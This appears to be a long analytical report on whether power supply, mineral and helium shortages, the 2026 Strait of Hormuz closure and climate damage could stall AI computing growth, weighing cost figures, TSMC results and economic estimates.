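Companies usually bypass the grid with behind-the-meter power, which they generate on their own side of the electricity meter. At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues put the full cost of small gas turbines and piston engines at $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, and the wait at one to three years. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, but they emit very little pollution apart from carbon dioxide, and crews can install them in weeks.

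Orders for generators at AI data centres have since surged. By September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 GW of binding orders, including about 20 GW from the second quarter. OpenAI was about to open a 1.4 GW campus in Texas with more than 500 gas engines, and Microsoft had signed contracts for over 5 GW of onsite power. But only about 3 GW of US computing capacity will be running on onsite generators by the end of the year.

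The IEA is much more sceptical. It expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas by 2030, mostly in the United States, and notes that developers would rather connect most data centres to the grid. In April 2026, satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the US projects. The agency also found that developers need to install 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because they can't draw on the grid when a generator fails or demand jumps.

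Demand at an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its rated power within a second, as thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. At Colossus 1, swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second put damaging stress on the turbine shafts, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the swings.

Air permits are another obstacle. A US plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year faces a full federal review, which can add years. Even with good pollution controls, a 250 MW gas plant running all year would emit about 241 tons of nitrogen oxides, so a gigawatt campus will usually exceed the threshold unless it uses fuel cells.

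Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico ran into several of these problems. Its developers designed two turbine plants to stay just below the 250-ton limit. In April 2026 they withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells that would emit 92% less nitrogen oxide, but in August the state's Supreme Court paused the permit process for the new design. The gas pipeline was due that month but still had no approved route, and Holbrook and colleagues don't expect gas to arrive before April 2027.

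Some orders will fail this way, but the IEA's range still looks too low. If developers installed only half of the equipment they had ordered by September, they would have about 37 GW.

AI could keep growing even if onsite generation supplied no power. Suppose American data centres got only half of the 15 GW of firm capacity that the country adds to its grid each year, and used all of it for AI. The extra 7.5 GW a year would raise the world's AI capacity from 30 GW to more than 67 GW in five years, without counting any growth abroad. If chips also became 40% more efficient each year and operators replaced their old chips, total computing power would grow about 12-fold over the five years, or 1.65-fold a year. Growth would slow sharply from 2.5-fold a year, but it would be far from stalling.

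### Nuclear power, renewables and China

Technology companies have signed many nuclear deals, but these will add little electricity this decade. The companies' conditional agreements to buy power from small modular reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in 2026, according to Modern Power Systems. These agreements let the buyer withdraw if the reactor is late or too expensive. Pandey and colleagues expect nuclear power to provide hardly any new electricity for data centres over the following three years.

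Deals with existing reactors can start sooner. Amazon plans a 1,200 MW data centre beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, which would reach full capacity by 2032. Amazon won't have to wait for new transmission lines, but the reactors already supply the grid, so other users will need power from elsewhere. Texas regulators review such deals for this reason. Under two deals they had approved by May 2026, the data centre must cut its demand or switch to backup power in an emergency, and the power plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

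The same companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. These contracts help pay for new wind and solar farms, but a data centre that buys as much solar electricity over a year as it uses still takes power from other plants at night.

China shows how quickly a country can build generating capacity. It added nearly 550 GW in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). Wind and solar made up 434 GW of China's total, according to the blog post *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. If those turbines and panels run at a sixth of their rated output on average, they will generate about 630 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

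Wind and solar provide much less firm capacity than those totals suggest, and China has coal plants to run when wind and sunlight are low. Even so, China's example makes it hard to blame the American shortage on physical limits. China's government plans power lines and plants together and can approve them quickly, while American developers depend on separate decisions by utilities, grid operators, states and courts. Companies that can't get power in the United States could also build some data centres abroad.

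### Gas or renewables, and what an emissions limit would change

Renewables are the largest source of new electricity for data centres worldwide. In 2025, the IEA's *Energy supply for AI* projected that they would meet nearly half of the growth in data centres' demand over the next five years, with gas and coal providing most of the rest. In the United States, data centres are shifting toward gas. Ostrovsky estimates that the nonrenewable share of their energy rose from about 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026. If Ontiveros and colleagues are right that onsite plants will power well over half of new American data centres from 2028, gas will supply most of the growth in the country where AI is expanding fastest.

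The effect of an emissions limit on AI would depend on its form. A carbon price would hardly slow AI. A gas plant supplying a steady 1 GW would emit about 4.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At $100 a tonne, that would cost $420 million a year, or about $700 for each H100 and its supporting equipment, which is less than 5% of the annual cost of renting the chip.

A cap on emissions from all power plants, with tradable permits, would have a similar effect. The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, around 2% of the electricity sector's total. AI companies could afford to buy permits from owners of old coal plants, who would earn more by closing the plants and selling their permits than by continuing to run them.

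A ban on new gas plants would be much more disruptive. It would take away the main alternative to the American grid just as the grid runs out of spare capacity. Energy Innovation, a US policy group, favours a mix of clean power, better transmission technology, flexible demand and efficiency over a rush to build. Flexible demand could provide the most capacity at first, perhaps enough for several years of growth. After that, growth would depend on how fast the country could build solar farms, batteries and transmission lines, and some developers would move their projects abroad. A ban could easily delay the American build-out by several years, but it would not stop growth for a decade unless other countries also adopted one and renewables expanded more slowly.

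## Could shortages of minerals, helium, water or fuel stop chip-making?

A developer with enough electricity still needs chips. Chip factories, called fabs, use hundreds of purified materials, and some of these come mostly from one country or even one town. Whether a shortage could stall AI depends on its cause. Depletion means too little of a material is left in the ground. Concentration means plenty is left but a few suppliers control it, so a war, a storm or an export ban can suddenly remove much of the world's supply. Slow expansion means mines or factories cannot grow as fast as demand.

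A depleted material stays scarce, which could stall AI if nothing replaced it. A supply that comes from only a few places can fail suddenly, but it usually recovers or other producers take over. When factories expand too slowly, output still rises every year, so AI keeps growing, though more slowly than its developers would like.

The table sorts six supplies that people often name as weak points. The reserve figures for copper, gallium and helium come from the US Geological Survey, and the shares for data centres in 2030 are IEA estimates from 2025.

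| Supply | Main problem | How much there is | Main suppliers | Use by AI or chip-making | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Slow expansion | 980 million tonnes, or 43 years of mining | Chile, DR Congo and Peru; China refines over 40% | Data centres, about 2% in 2030 | Aluminium in cables, recycled copper |
| Gallium | Concentration | Over 1 million tonnes in bauxite, most of it hard to recover | China, about 99% | Data centres, about 11% in 2030 | Silicon in power supplies |
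| High-purity quartz | Concentration | Deposits in several countries, few as pure | Two companies in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, 70–90% | Small, since solar panels take more | Other deposits, synthetic quartz |
| Helium | Concentration | About 40 billion cubic metres, or over 200 years | United States, Qatar, Russia | All chips, about 24% | Almost none, but fabs can recycle it |
| Water | Concentration in local reservoirs | Rain renews it | Local utilities | TSMC, under 1% of Taiwan's use | Recycling, desalination |
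| High-bandwidth memory | Slow expansion | Factories make it | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all of it | Slower kinds of memory |

### Copper and the energy transition

Copper is the closest of the six to a depletion problem. Mining companies produced about 23 million tonnes in 2024, and at that rate the Geological Survey's estimate of 980 million tonnes of reserves would last 43 years. But copper reserves, like oil reserves, can grow. In the mid-1990s they were about 310 million tonnes. Companies have since mined more than 450 million tonnes, yet reserves have tripled because geologists found more ore and higher prices made poorer ore worth mining.

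The IEA calculates that the average grade of copper ore has fallen by 40% since 1991, so miners have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. A new mine takes about 17 years to go from discovery to production. In 2025 the IEA warned that existing and planned mines could supply 30% less copper than the world would need in 2035. If that happened, prices would have to rise until some buyers went without.

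In a copper shortage, data centre developers would be among the last buyers to be priced out. A commonly cited figure is 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, or 27,000 tonnes for a 1 GW data centre. At $12,000 a tonne, this copper costs about $320 million, less than 1% of the site's $45 billion price. Even if developers built 50 GW a year, they would use only about 5% of the world's annual supply of refined copper. AI would need close to a quarter of that supply only if the current growth trend held until 2030 and developers added 240 GW in that year.

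An electric car contains roughly 50 kg of copper, so the 20 million sold in 2025 used about a million tonnes, twice what the IEA expects data centres to need in 2030. Critics are right that AI and the energy transition draw on the same mines, but AI uses far less copper. A copper shortage would affect AI mainly through transformers and power lines, which are already slow to arrive.

The transition also needs lithium, nickel, cobalt and rare earths. At 2024 production rates, reserves would last about 125 years for lithium, over 200 for rare earths, and 35 to 40 for nickel and cobalt. They would run out sooner if demand multiplied, as it probably will for lithium. But carmakers increasingly use lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no nickel or cobalt. These batteries' share of the electric-car market rose from less than a tenth in 2020 to nearly half by 2024.

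Refining is more vulnerable than the supply of ore. For the main energy minerals, three countries typically do 86% of the refining, according to the IEA, and China leads in almost all of them. An export ban could therefore delay batteries and wind turbines long before any ore ran out.

### Gallium

A country can dominate the supply of a material for reasons that have little to do with geology, as China does with gallium. Gallium occurs in small amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and refiners can extract it as a by-product. Producers in several other countries stopped extracting it when cheap Chinese gallium made them unprofitable. China began to require export licences in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025. *Impact Of The West Asian War On AI Development and Diffusion* (Reddy and Reddy, 2026) describes these restrictions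 as China using its control of mineral processing as a weapon in its trade war with the United States.

AI processors are made of silicon, and data centres use gallium mostly in the electronics that convert power and in lasers for optical links. Power supplies can use silicon instead, though silicon versions waste more electricity. A plant planned at an Alcoa refinery in Western Australia would make about 100 tonnes of gallium a year, roughly a tenth of world output. A complete Chinese ban on gallium exports would be expensive and could delay some equipment for a few years, until new plants opened.

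### The memory shortage

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits AI more than any other shortage today, and scarce materials are not the cause. Manufacturers make this memory by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor, so that data travels only a short distance. Each bit takes about three times as much silicon wafer as a bit of ordinary memory, so making more memory for AI leaves manufacturers much less capacity to make memory for phones and laptops.

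South Korean companies make nearly 80% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and 70% of its ordinary working memory, according to Reddy and Reddy. New fabs take years to build and equip. The IEA expects the shortage to last through at least the end of 2027, and buyers have been bidding fiercely for the existing supply. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* cites two BlackRock portfolio managers who found that microchip component prices had risen 17-fold in a year. They blamed exponential growth in demand, whereas prices jumped in 2020 because supply chains had broken down.

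TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI processors, has a similar problem. Its capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to *TSMC Sees No Sign at All of Slowing Chip Demand* (Park, 2026, in Korean). The company is adding fabs, but a new one in Tainan will not reach volume production until the first half of 2027, and one in Japan will follow in 2028.

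### The 2021 drought in Taiwan

Fabs rinse each wafer many times with extremely pure water. No typhoon made landfall in Taiwan in 2020, for the first time in 56 years, and by the following spring several reservoirs were less than a tenth full.

The government first stopped irrigation on about 74,000 hectares, around a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated land, and compensated the farmers. From early 2021 it also reduced the water supply to large industrial users, by up to 15% in the worst-affected areas. From April, homes and businesses in parts of central Taiwan went without running water for two days a week. Heavy rain allowed the government to lift the restrictions in June.

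The drought did not visibly affect TSMC's output. The company recycled more of its water and brought in the rest by tanker truck. Its revenue from April to June 2021, when the water restrictions were tightest, was 19.8% higher than a year earlier.

TSMC uses less than 1% of Taiwan's water and farms use about 70%, so a small cut in farm use frees a great deal for fabs. But the government allocated this water to TSMC, which did not have to outbid anyone for it. The arrangement also depended on farmers accepting a lost season, which they would be much less willing to do every year. A drier climate would leave TSMC relying on recycling and desalination, which cost more but do not depend on rain.

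### The 2024 hurricane at Spruce Pine

To make wafers, manufacturers melt silicon at over 1,400°C and slowly pull a single crystal from the melt. The quartz crucible holding the melt must be extremely pure, because its impurities seep into the silicon. Most of the quartz for these crucibles comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina.

Hurricane Helene dropped about 60 centimetres of rain on the town in September 2024, flooding roads, breaking the railway and cutting off electricity. Both quartz companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, stopped production on 26 September. Their mines and plants had only minor damage. Sibelco restarted after two weeks, on 10 October, and The Quartz Corp did so that autumn too.

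World chip sales between October and December were 17% higher than a year earlier, and sales in the next quarter were up almost 19%. The second figure is the better test of the storm's effect, because a quartz shortage would take months to affect crucibles, then wafers, then finished chips. The Quartz Corp had said soon after the storm that it was not worried about shortages, since it and its customers kept stocks in several places.

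Two weeks is too short to show what would happen if the mines closed for good. Crucible makers would have to test and approve quartz from other deposits, or synthetic quartz, and wafer makers might get fewer usable wafers from the new crucibles for a while. Quartz is such a small part of a chip's cost that the industry could afford a very expensive replacement.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

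The largest test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Shipping mostly stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and about a third of its helium, which Qatar separates from natural gas. In March, Iran attacked Ras Laffan, the Qatari industrial complex that produces both.

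Gas prices rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia by early April, according to Epoch AI. They hardly changed in the United States, which produces more gas than it uses. American export terminals were already full before the war, so foreign buyers could not bid for more American gas. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea were much more exposed, because each gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas that it has to import by ship.

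Fabs use helium directly, to carry heat away from the back of a wafer while a machine etches circuits into it. A physicist told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon could do the same job but might cost 10,000 times as much. Helium is hard to stockpile because its atoms are small enough to leak out of most containers.

Taiwan was vulnerable because its chipmakers relied heavily on Qatar. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in 2025 Qatar supplied nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports, a trade category that includes helium, up from 46% four years earlier. The United States had finished selling its helium reserve in 2024.

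A ceasefire in April brought little shipping back to the Strait of Hormuz. Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June, but its Revolutionary Guard declared the strait shut again days later, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). In August no Qatari LNG tankers visibly passed through, though some may have crossed with their transponders off. Traffic reached a two-month high in September, according to gCaptain's *Qatar Boosts LNG Traffic Via Hormuz as Global Shortage Bites* (2026). Even so, Qatar extended its suspension of deliveries to major Asian and European buyers into November and early December, as The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) reported.

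Other governments made the helium shortage worse by limiting exports. Russia restricted exports in April to protect its own supply (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). China temporarily banned exports on 10 July, which Hsiao took as a sign that Beijing expected the disruption to last (2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

### Damage to data centres and capital in the Gulf

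In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, calls this the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's services. The Revolutionary Guard also threatened Stargate UAE, a 1 GW site under construction for OpenAI.

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar had plans for 8 to 10 GW of AI capacity, compared with 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025. Soliman expects the plans to go ahead because the region still has cheap energy and governments willing to pay $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar would continue. But Soliman relies partly on conversations with Gulf officials, who have reason to sound confident, and reports that the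 American technology companies were mostly silent about their plans. If those companies built elsewhere, the effect on AI would be a delay while they found sites with power.

The war also reduced the Gulf's oil income, which helps fund AI companies. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* cites a Reuters report that three Gulf states were reviewing how they invested their sovereign wealth, though Saudi Arabia and the UAE said their long-term plans had not changed. Epoch AI estimates that Gulf investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI. Losing all of that money would badly hurt some start-ups, but it would reduce total AI investment, which is near $1 trillion, by less than a tenth.

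### Epoch AI's forecast in April

On 10 April, about six weeks into the war, Epoch AI predicted in its newsletter that even many more months of closure would probably not interrupt the production of AI chips. The author said they were not an expert in war or gas markets and based the argument on the economics of chips.

TSMC used 25,000 GWh of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total. At NT$3.81 per kilowatt-hour, the price Epoch AI used, that electricity cost NT$95 billion, or 3.3% of the company's NT$2.89 trillion revenue that year. Epoch AI slightly understated the share, putting the cost at $3 billion, or just under 3% of revenue.

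Even if TSMC's power price had risen by 70%, as much as gas had, its electricity bill would have gone from 3.3% to only 5.6% of revenue. More than half of TSMC's revenue is operating profit, so electricity would have to become over 15 times as expensive to eliminate that profit. Nvidia, which sells many of the chips, also has very large margins and could absorb part of the cost.

Besides high prices, fabs could face power rationing if a government had to deal with an actual shortage. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to put fabs ahead of other industries, and thought the United States might step in to make sure Taiwan got enough gas.

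The newsletter relied on experts who expected chipmakers to outbid other users for helium. Arithmetic supports them. If chipmakers use 24% of the world's helium and 30% disappears, the remaining 70% is almost three times what they need. For chipmakers to keep their full supply, other users would have to cut their use by about 40%. At around $14 a cubic metre, a typical price before the war, the helium used in chip-making cost roughly $600 million a year, or about 0.1% of world chip sales. Even at ten times that price, it would cost only about 1% of sales.

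The forecast was less optimistic about planned data centres in Europe and Asia, where higher power costs might end some projects. It also excluded a dramatic escalation or a severe global recession.

### What had happened by the autumn

TSMC grew throughout the disruption.

| Period in 2026 | State of supplies from the Gulf | TSMC's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | Strait mostly closed from 28 February, Ras Laffan damaged in March | $35.9 billion |
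| April–June | Ceasefire in April, brief reopening in June | about $40 billion |
| July–September | No visible Qatari LNG shipments in August, some in September | $46.7 billion |
| October–December | Qatari deliveries to major buyers still suspended in November | $52.3–54.3 billion (forecast) |

TSMC's third-quarter revenue was 41.2% higher than a year earlier in US dollars, and its profit rose by 68.7% in Taiwan dollars (Nordqvist, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, 2026). TSMC might have grown even faster without the war, so its own forecasts are a better comparison than the previous year's results. On 16 April, the company expected revenue to rise by more than 30% over the year (TSMC, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), and it is now on course for more than 40%. Its July results statement forecast third-quarter revenue of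 $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion (TSMC, 2026), and actual revenue was above that range.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because it can rise when a company charges more. But shipments rose too. For example, Broadcom delivered 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter than in the second.

Higher material costs had little visible effect on TSMC's profit margin. The company had warned in April that higher prices for gases and chemicals might reduce its profits. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.2% in the first quarter and 66.4% in the third. The margin fell between the second and third quarters, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes this to the company's newest manufacturing process, which is expensive to start up.

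TSMC also did not delay its next generation of chips. In both April and October, it planned to start volume production of its A14 process in 2028. Between those months, it raised its planned investment for 2026 from at most $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

Asian buyers also found other sources of helium. By July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Taiwan had replaced its dominant supplier in less than five months. South Korea's stocks were expected to last only until June, so stockpiles alone cannot explain why its memory-chip makers kept operating.

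In early November, about 30% of the world's helium supply was still missing, but Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company closing a plant. Smaller chipmakers had a harder time. Polar Semiconductor, which has a fab in Minnesota, buys helium from three suppliers, and one had restricted deliveries.

So the forecast was right about chip-making. The worst shortages and price rises for AI hardware in 2026 were in memory, and they came mainly from demand. According to Park, TSMC told investors in October that demand for its chips exceeded supply, even after it had checked whether its customers could finance and power them. It expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

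Effects through the wider economy are harder to judge. In the spring, Transformer warned that expensive energy could raise inflation and interest rates, making AI harder to finance. By October, investors were selling Asian chip shares because they feared higher American interest rates and doubted that AI companies could keep paying for so much construction. That fits the warning, but the war was only one possible cause of the inflation, and TSMC's orders had not yet fallen.

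### Where buying power runs out

Chip-making continued through all three shocks because fabs use a modest share of each material and turn it into very valuable products. Other users cut back instead, including Taiwanese rice farmers and buyers of helium for less profitable purposes. This is good evidence against the stall argument's last premise, at least for disruptions of up to about eight months.

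Money helps less when a government refuses to sell. Chipmakers could not have bought helium from China at any price during a complete export ban, and Taiwan's chipmakers coped partly because the United States, which produced a third of the world's helium, was a friendly supplier. If several large producers had joined an embargo against Taiwan, being able to outbid other users would not have helped.

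AI companies also can't gain much supply by outbidding other buyers once AI is the main user. AI already takes almost all high-bandwidth memory, so few other buyers are left. TSMC is moving in the same direction. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI, brought in 61% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Even if AI chips displaced everything else, that share could grow only about 1.6-fold. After that, AI's supply of chips could grow only as fast as TSMC built fabs and improved its designs. Output would still rise, but this would be a serious slowdown for an industry used to 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power.

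A short shock is weak evidence about permanent scarcity for other reasons too. Companies can draw on their stocks for a few months, but the stocks eventually run out if nobody refills them. Helium was also unusually plentiful before the 2026 shock. According to Axios, the credit-rating agency Moody's noted that the market had been in surplus as recently as 2025, with prices falling. And people tolerate a shortage more readily when they expect it to end. A hospital can delay buying an MRI scanner, which needs liquid helium, but not indefinitely.

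If the missing 30% of helium never came back and nobody found more, chipmakers would start by using 24 of the remaining 70 units. If their use grew by 7% a year, in line with TSMC's past growth in capacity, they would need all 70 units after about 16 years. At 15% a year, that would take less than eight years. Long before then, they would be competing for helium with hospitals, laboratories and rocket companies that could not easily give it up.

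Unlike a sudden shortage, however, a lasting one would give people time to adapt. Fabs could capture and reuse much more of their helium, and gas producers could separate helium that they now release into the air. A company called Blue Spruce Operating already plans a new processing plant in Wyoming. A permanent loss of helium would stall AI only if all such efforts failed for a decade or more. Known gas fields contain over 200 years' supply.

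## Could climate damage disrupt computing or the economy that pays for it?

Climate change could slow AI by damaging data centres and chip plants, or by making the world poorer, which would leave less money to build them. Weather already causes outages, but so far these have been short and local. The economic damage could be much larger, and economists' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten.

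### Heat and the power left for computing

Hot weather increases a data centre's electricity use while leaving the grid with less power to spare. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its chillers need more power to remove that heat when the air outside is hot. People turn up the air conditioning in homes and offices during the same hours. Power lines can safely carry less current when they are hot, and power stations that burn fuel become less efficient.

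Hot weather can reduce computing even if the grid holds up, because cooling takes more of the limited power a site can draw. Suppose a site can draw 1,000 MW and cools itself without water. If its PUE (total power divided by the power used for computing) rises to 1.5 on a hot afternoon, only 667 MW reaches the computers. Evaporating some water to help the chillers lowers the peak hourly PUE by roughly 10% to 30%, according to *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026). A 20% reduction would lower this site's PUE to 1.2 and leave 833 MW for computing, a quarter more.

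That solution requires water. In ABC News' *Heat adds to strains on areas with data centers* (2026), Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's environmental effects at the University of California, Riverside, called a heat wave "almost the worst situation for data center operation" because operators must choose between cooling that uses a lot of electricity and cooling that uses a lot of water. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) compares 4,147 US data centre locations with local water supplies. Nearly 75% of the locations face water stress for at least one month a year, about 30% face extreme stress for at least one month, and 12% face stress all year.

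*Extreme heat offers sneak peak of grid's data center challenges* (Storrow, 2026) reports that electricity demand reached record highs in the summer of 2026 on three American grids, those of PJM, Texas and the Southwest Power Pool, which serves the Great Plains. Prices soared in PJM, and the Southwest Power Pool took emergency measures. Texas avoided both, which Storrow attributes to its large supply of solar power and batteries. Solar power is well suited to meeting demand during extreme heat because the hottest hours are usually sunny.

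Cooling systems can also fail outright. In July 2022, temperatures in Britain passed 40°C for the first time, exceeding the old national record by more than 1.5°C. Google's and Oracle's cooling systems in London could not keep up, and both companies had to shut down equipment for several hours.

### Floods, storms and the exposure studies

Floods can do more lasting damage. In May 2024, floods in Porto Alegre, Brazil, shut down several data centres. Some on upper floors kept running for a week before operators switched them off, according to *Analyzing the Effect of an Extreme Weather Event on Telecommunications* (2025), which recommends putting backup sites at least 30 km away, preferably on higher ground. Severe weather also caused a third of the losses in the insurer Zurich's coverage of US data centre construction over the past three years, according to The News International's *Europe's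 heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure* (2026).

Two risk-analysis companies published surveys in June 2026 with very different headline figures. First Street's *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026) finds that 79% of the world's data centre capacity is in markets with a high risk of flood, wind or wildfire, and 54% is in markets with serious heat or drought. XDI's *Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk and Resilience* (2026) puts only 154 of 2,595 planned data centres (6%) at high risk of damage.

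The surveys measure different things. First Street assigns each of 97 markets, such as Northern Virginia, a single level of risk. If a market has at least 50 days a year above 32°C, for example, all its capacity counts as exposed to heat. XDI models 11 hazards at each site and calls a site high-risk if expected annual damage is at least 1% of the building's replacement cost. XDI's figure is a better guide to how many buildings the weather might wreck, though it leaves out the servers, which are most of an AI data centre's cost. First Street's figure is more useful for judging the risk to the surrounding roads, substations and water supplies.

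Both measures leave out some risks. First Street ranks London as the second-safest of its 97 markets, but London had the 2022 outages because engineers had designed its cooling systems for milder weather.

XDI assumes basic construction in its 6% figure. With more resilient designs, the high-risk share falls from 4% to 1% in the United States, from 22% to 7% in South Korea and from 20% to 11% in South-East Asia. But all six planned sites in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, on France's Atlantic coast, stay at high risk from coastal flooding even with these designs.

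The risk also grows slowly. In XDI's 2025 survey of more than 8,600 data centres, 6.25% were at high risk, rising to 7.13% by 2050, according to Sustainability Online's *Climate change poses a growing risk to data centre infrastructure*.

Failures elsewhere could disrupt data centres more than direct damage to them. XDI modelled 138 existing and planned European sites and estimated the share of the year that weather would make them unavailable. Including failures of local utilities, regional economies and suppliers raised that share about tenfold, to nearly 2%. XDI expects it to triple by 2100 if emissions are very high.

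Even a 6% loss would be small for an industry growing this fast. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a 2% loss sets the total back by about eight days, and a 6% loss by less than four weeks.

### Chip plants and the cost of adapting

Chip plants are harder to replace than data centres because there are far fewer of them. If a storm shuts one data centre, its owner can move work to another, and a training run can restart from its last saved copy. TSMC's most advanced plants have no equivalent elsewhere. A chip plant can also lose weeks of production after a short power cut, because engineers have to discard unfinished wafers and recalibrate the machines. Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, took more than a month to recover after the local utility cut its power during a winter storm in February 2021.

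Chip-making nevertheless continued through the 2021 drought in Taiwan and the 2024 hurricane at Spruce Pine. To stall AI, weather would have to shut down several of TSMC's main sites for years. A typhoon could badly damage one site, but the company has fabs in several Taiwanese cities and is building more abroad.

Data centre companies already have ways to adapt. Microsoft's newer AI data centres cool the chips directly and use no water for cooling, according to The Star's *The hidden threat to the AI boom no one is talking about* (2026). Google assesses local watersheds before it builds, and uses air cooling or recycled water where supplies are at high risk.

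Insurance premiums give a rough idea of what companies would pay if they adapted badly. XDI cites an estimate by the reinsurer Swiss Re that data centre premiums total $10.6 billion a year. Without adaptation, premiums could triple or quadruple by 2050, according to DCNN's *Global data centres face rising climate risks, XDI report warns*. Four times today's total would be about $42 billion, or 4% of what the world now invests in AI each year. Some sites might become uninsurable, leaving their owners to build elsewhere or bear the risk themselves. These costs would make AI more expensive but are much too small to stall it.

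### How economists estimate the damage to GDP

Economists estimate how warming affects output by studying what happened after unusually warm years. Most compare countries. If France has a hot year and Canada does not, they check whether France's economy then does worse than usual relative to Canada's. These studies imply that a permanent 1°C of warming reduces output by 1% to 3%.

To isolate the effect of local heat, economists using this method subtract anything that affects all countries in the same year. If a warmer planet brings more droughts and storms almost everywhere, their estimates leave out much of that damage.

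Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, use the average temperature of the whole planet instead. Their calculation has three steps:

1. They separate natural swings in global temperature, such as those from El Niño or volcanoes, from the long-term trend.
2. They track world output per person over the ten years after each swing. In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a swing of 1°C would reduce it by up to 14%, with the largest loss after six years.
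3. They adjust for the fact that these swings partly fade, while global warming lasts. This raises the loss to 22% for a permanent 1°C.

A longer record, covering 43 countries since 1860, gives a loss of 34%. When Bilal and Känzig apply the same method to each country's own temperature, they get only 3%, so most of the difference comes from using global temperature. They find that globally warm years bring more extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which explain about half of the loss.

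The weakness of their method is that there is only one planet to observe, so any other worldwide event that happens to follow warm years can look like climate damage. Bilal and Känzig control for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and the result holds up. But they also have to extrapolate from natural temperature swings far smaller than 1°C. Their result implies that the world would already be about 25% richer if it had not warmed between 1960 and 2019, which is a lot of damage for earlier researchers to have missed. They reply that the loss built up slowly and that ordinary booms and recessions hid it.

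### A retracted estimate and a stress test

The best-known high estimate came from Kotz, Levermann and Wenz's *The economic commitment of climate change* (*Nature*, 2024). They used weather and output records from more than 1,600 regions and concluded that past emissions had already committed the world to a 19% loss of income by 2050. A network of central banks then built the result into its climate scenarios (EDHEC Climate Institute, *Climate economics isn't broken*).

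Critics found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had strongly affected the results. They also argued that the researchers had overstated their certainty by treating neighbouring regions, which have similar weather, as independent evidence. After the researchers corrected both problems, their central estimate fell only to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper in December 2025, planning to submit a new version, according to their institute's statement, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (PIK, 2025).

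British actuaries have published even more alarming figures. In *Planetary Solvency*, Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should manage the Earth as an insurer manages its balance sheet, by identifying what could ruin it and acting early to prevent that. Their professional body, the IFoA (2025), warned of a 50% loss of GDP between 2070 and 2090. The team also describes a possible 25% loss if warming reaches 2°C by 2050, according to the University of Exeter's *Risk-informed policies needed to avoid climate meltdown*.

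*Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the damage curve behind these figures comes from a reverse stress test, in which an insurer assumes that it has failed and works backwards to the cause. The paper assumes that people can't adapt beyond a certain level of warming, sets the loss at 100% of GDP there, and draws a curve down to the present. The method is useful for planning against disaster, but the size of the loss is mostly an assumption, not a measurement.

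The table compares losses for 2035 and 2050. The conventional method's figures are based on further warming of 0.3°C by 2035 and 0.7°C by 2050, close to the path that Bilal and Känzig use. For the two high estimates, the 2035 figures lie on a straight line from zero in 2024 to each 2050 estimate.

| Estimate | Loss of GDP in 2035 | Loss of GDP in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 1–3% per 1°C | 0.3–0.9% | 0.7–2% |
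| Kotz and colleagues, revised | about 7% | 17% (range 6–31%) |
| Bilal and Känzig | about 12% | 28% |
| Actuaries' warning, with 2°C by 2050 | no figure | 25% |

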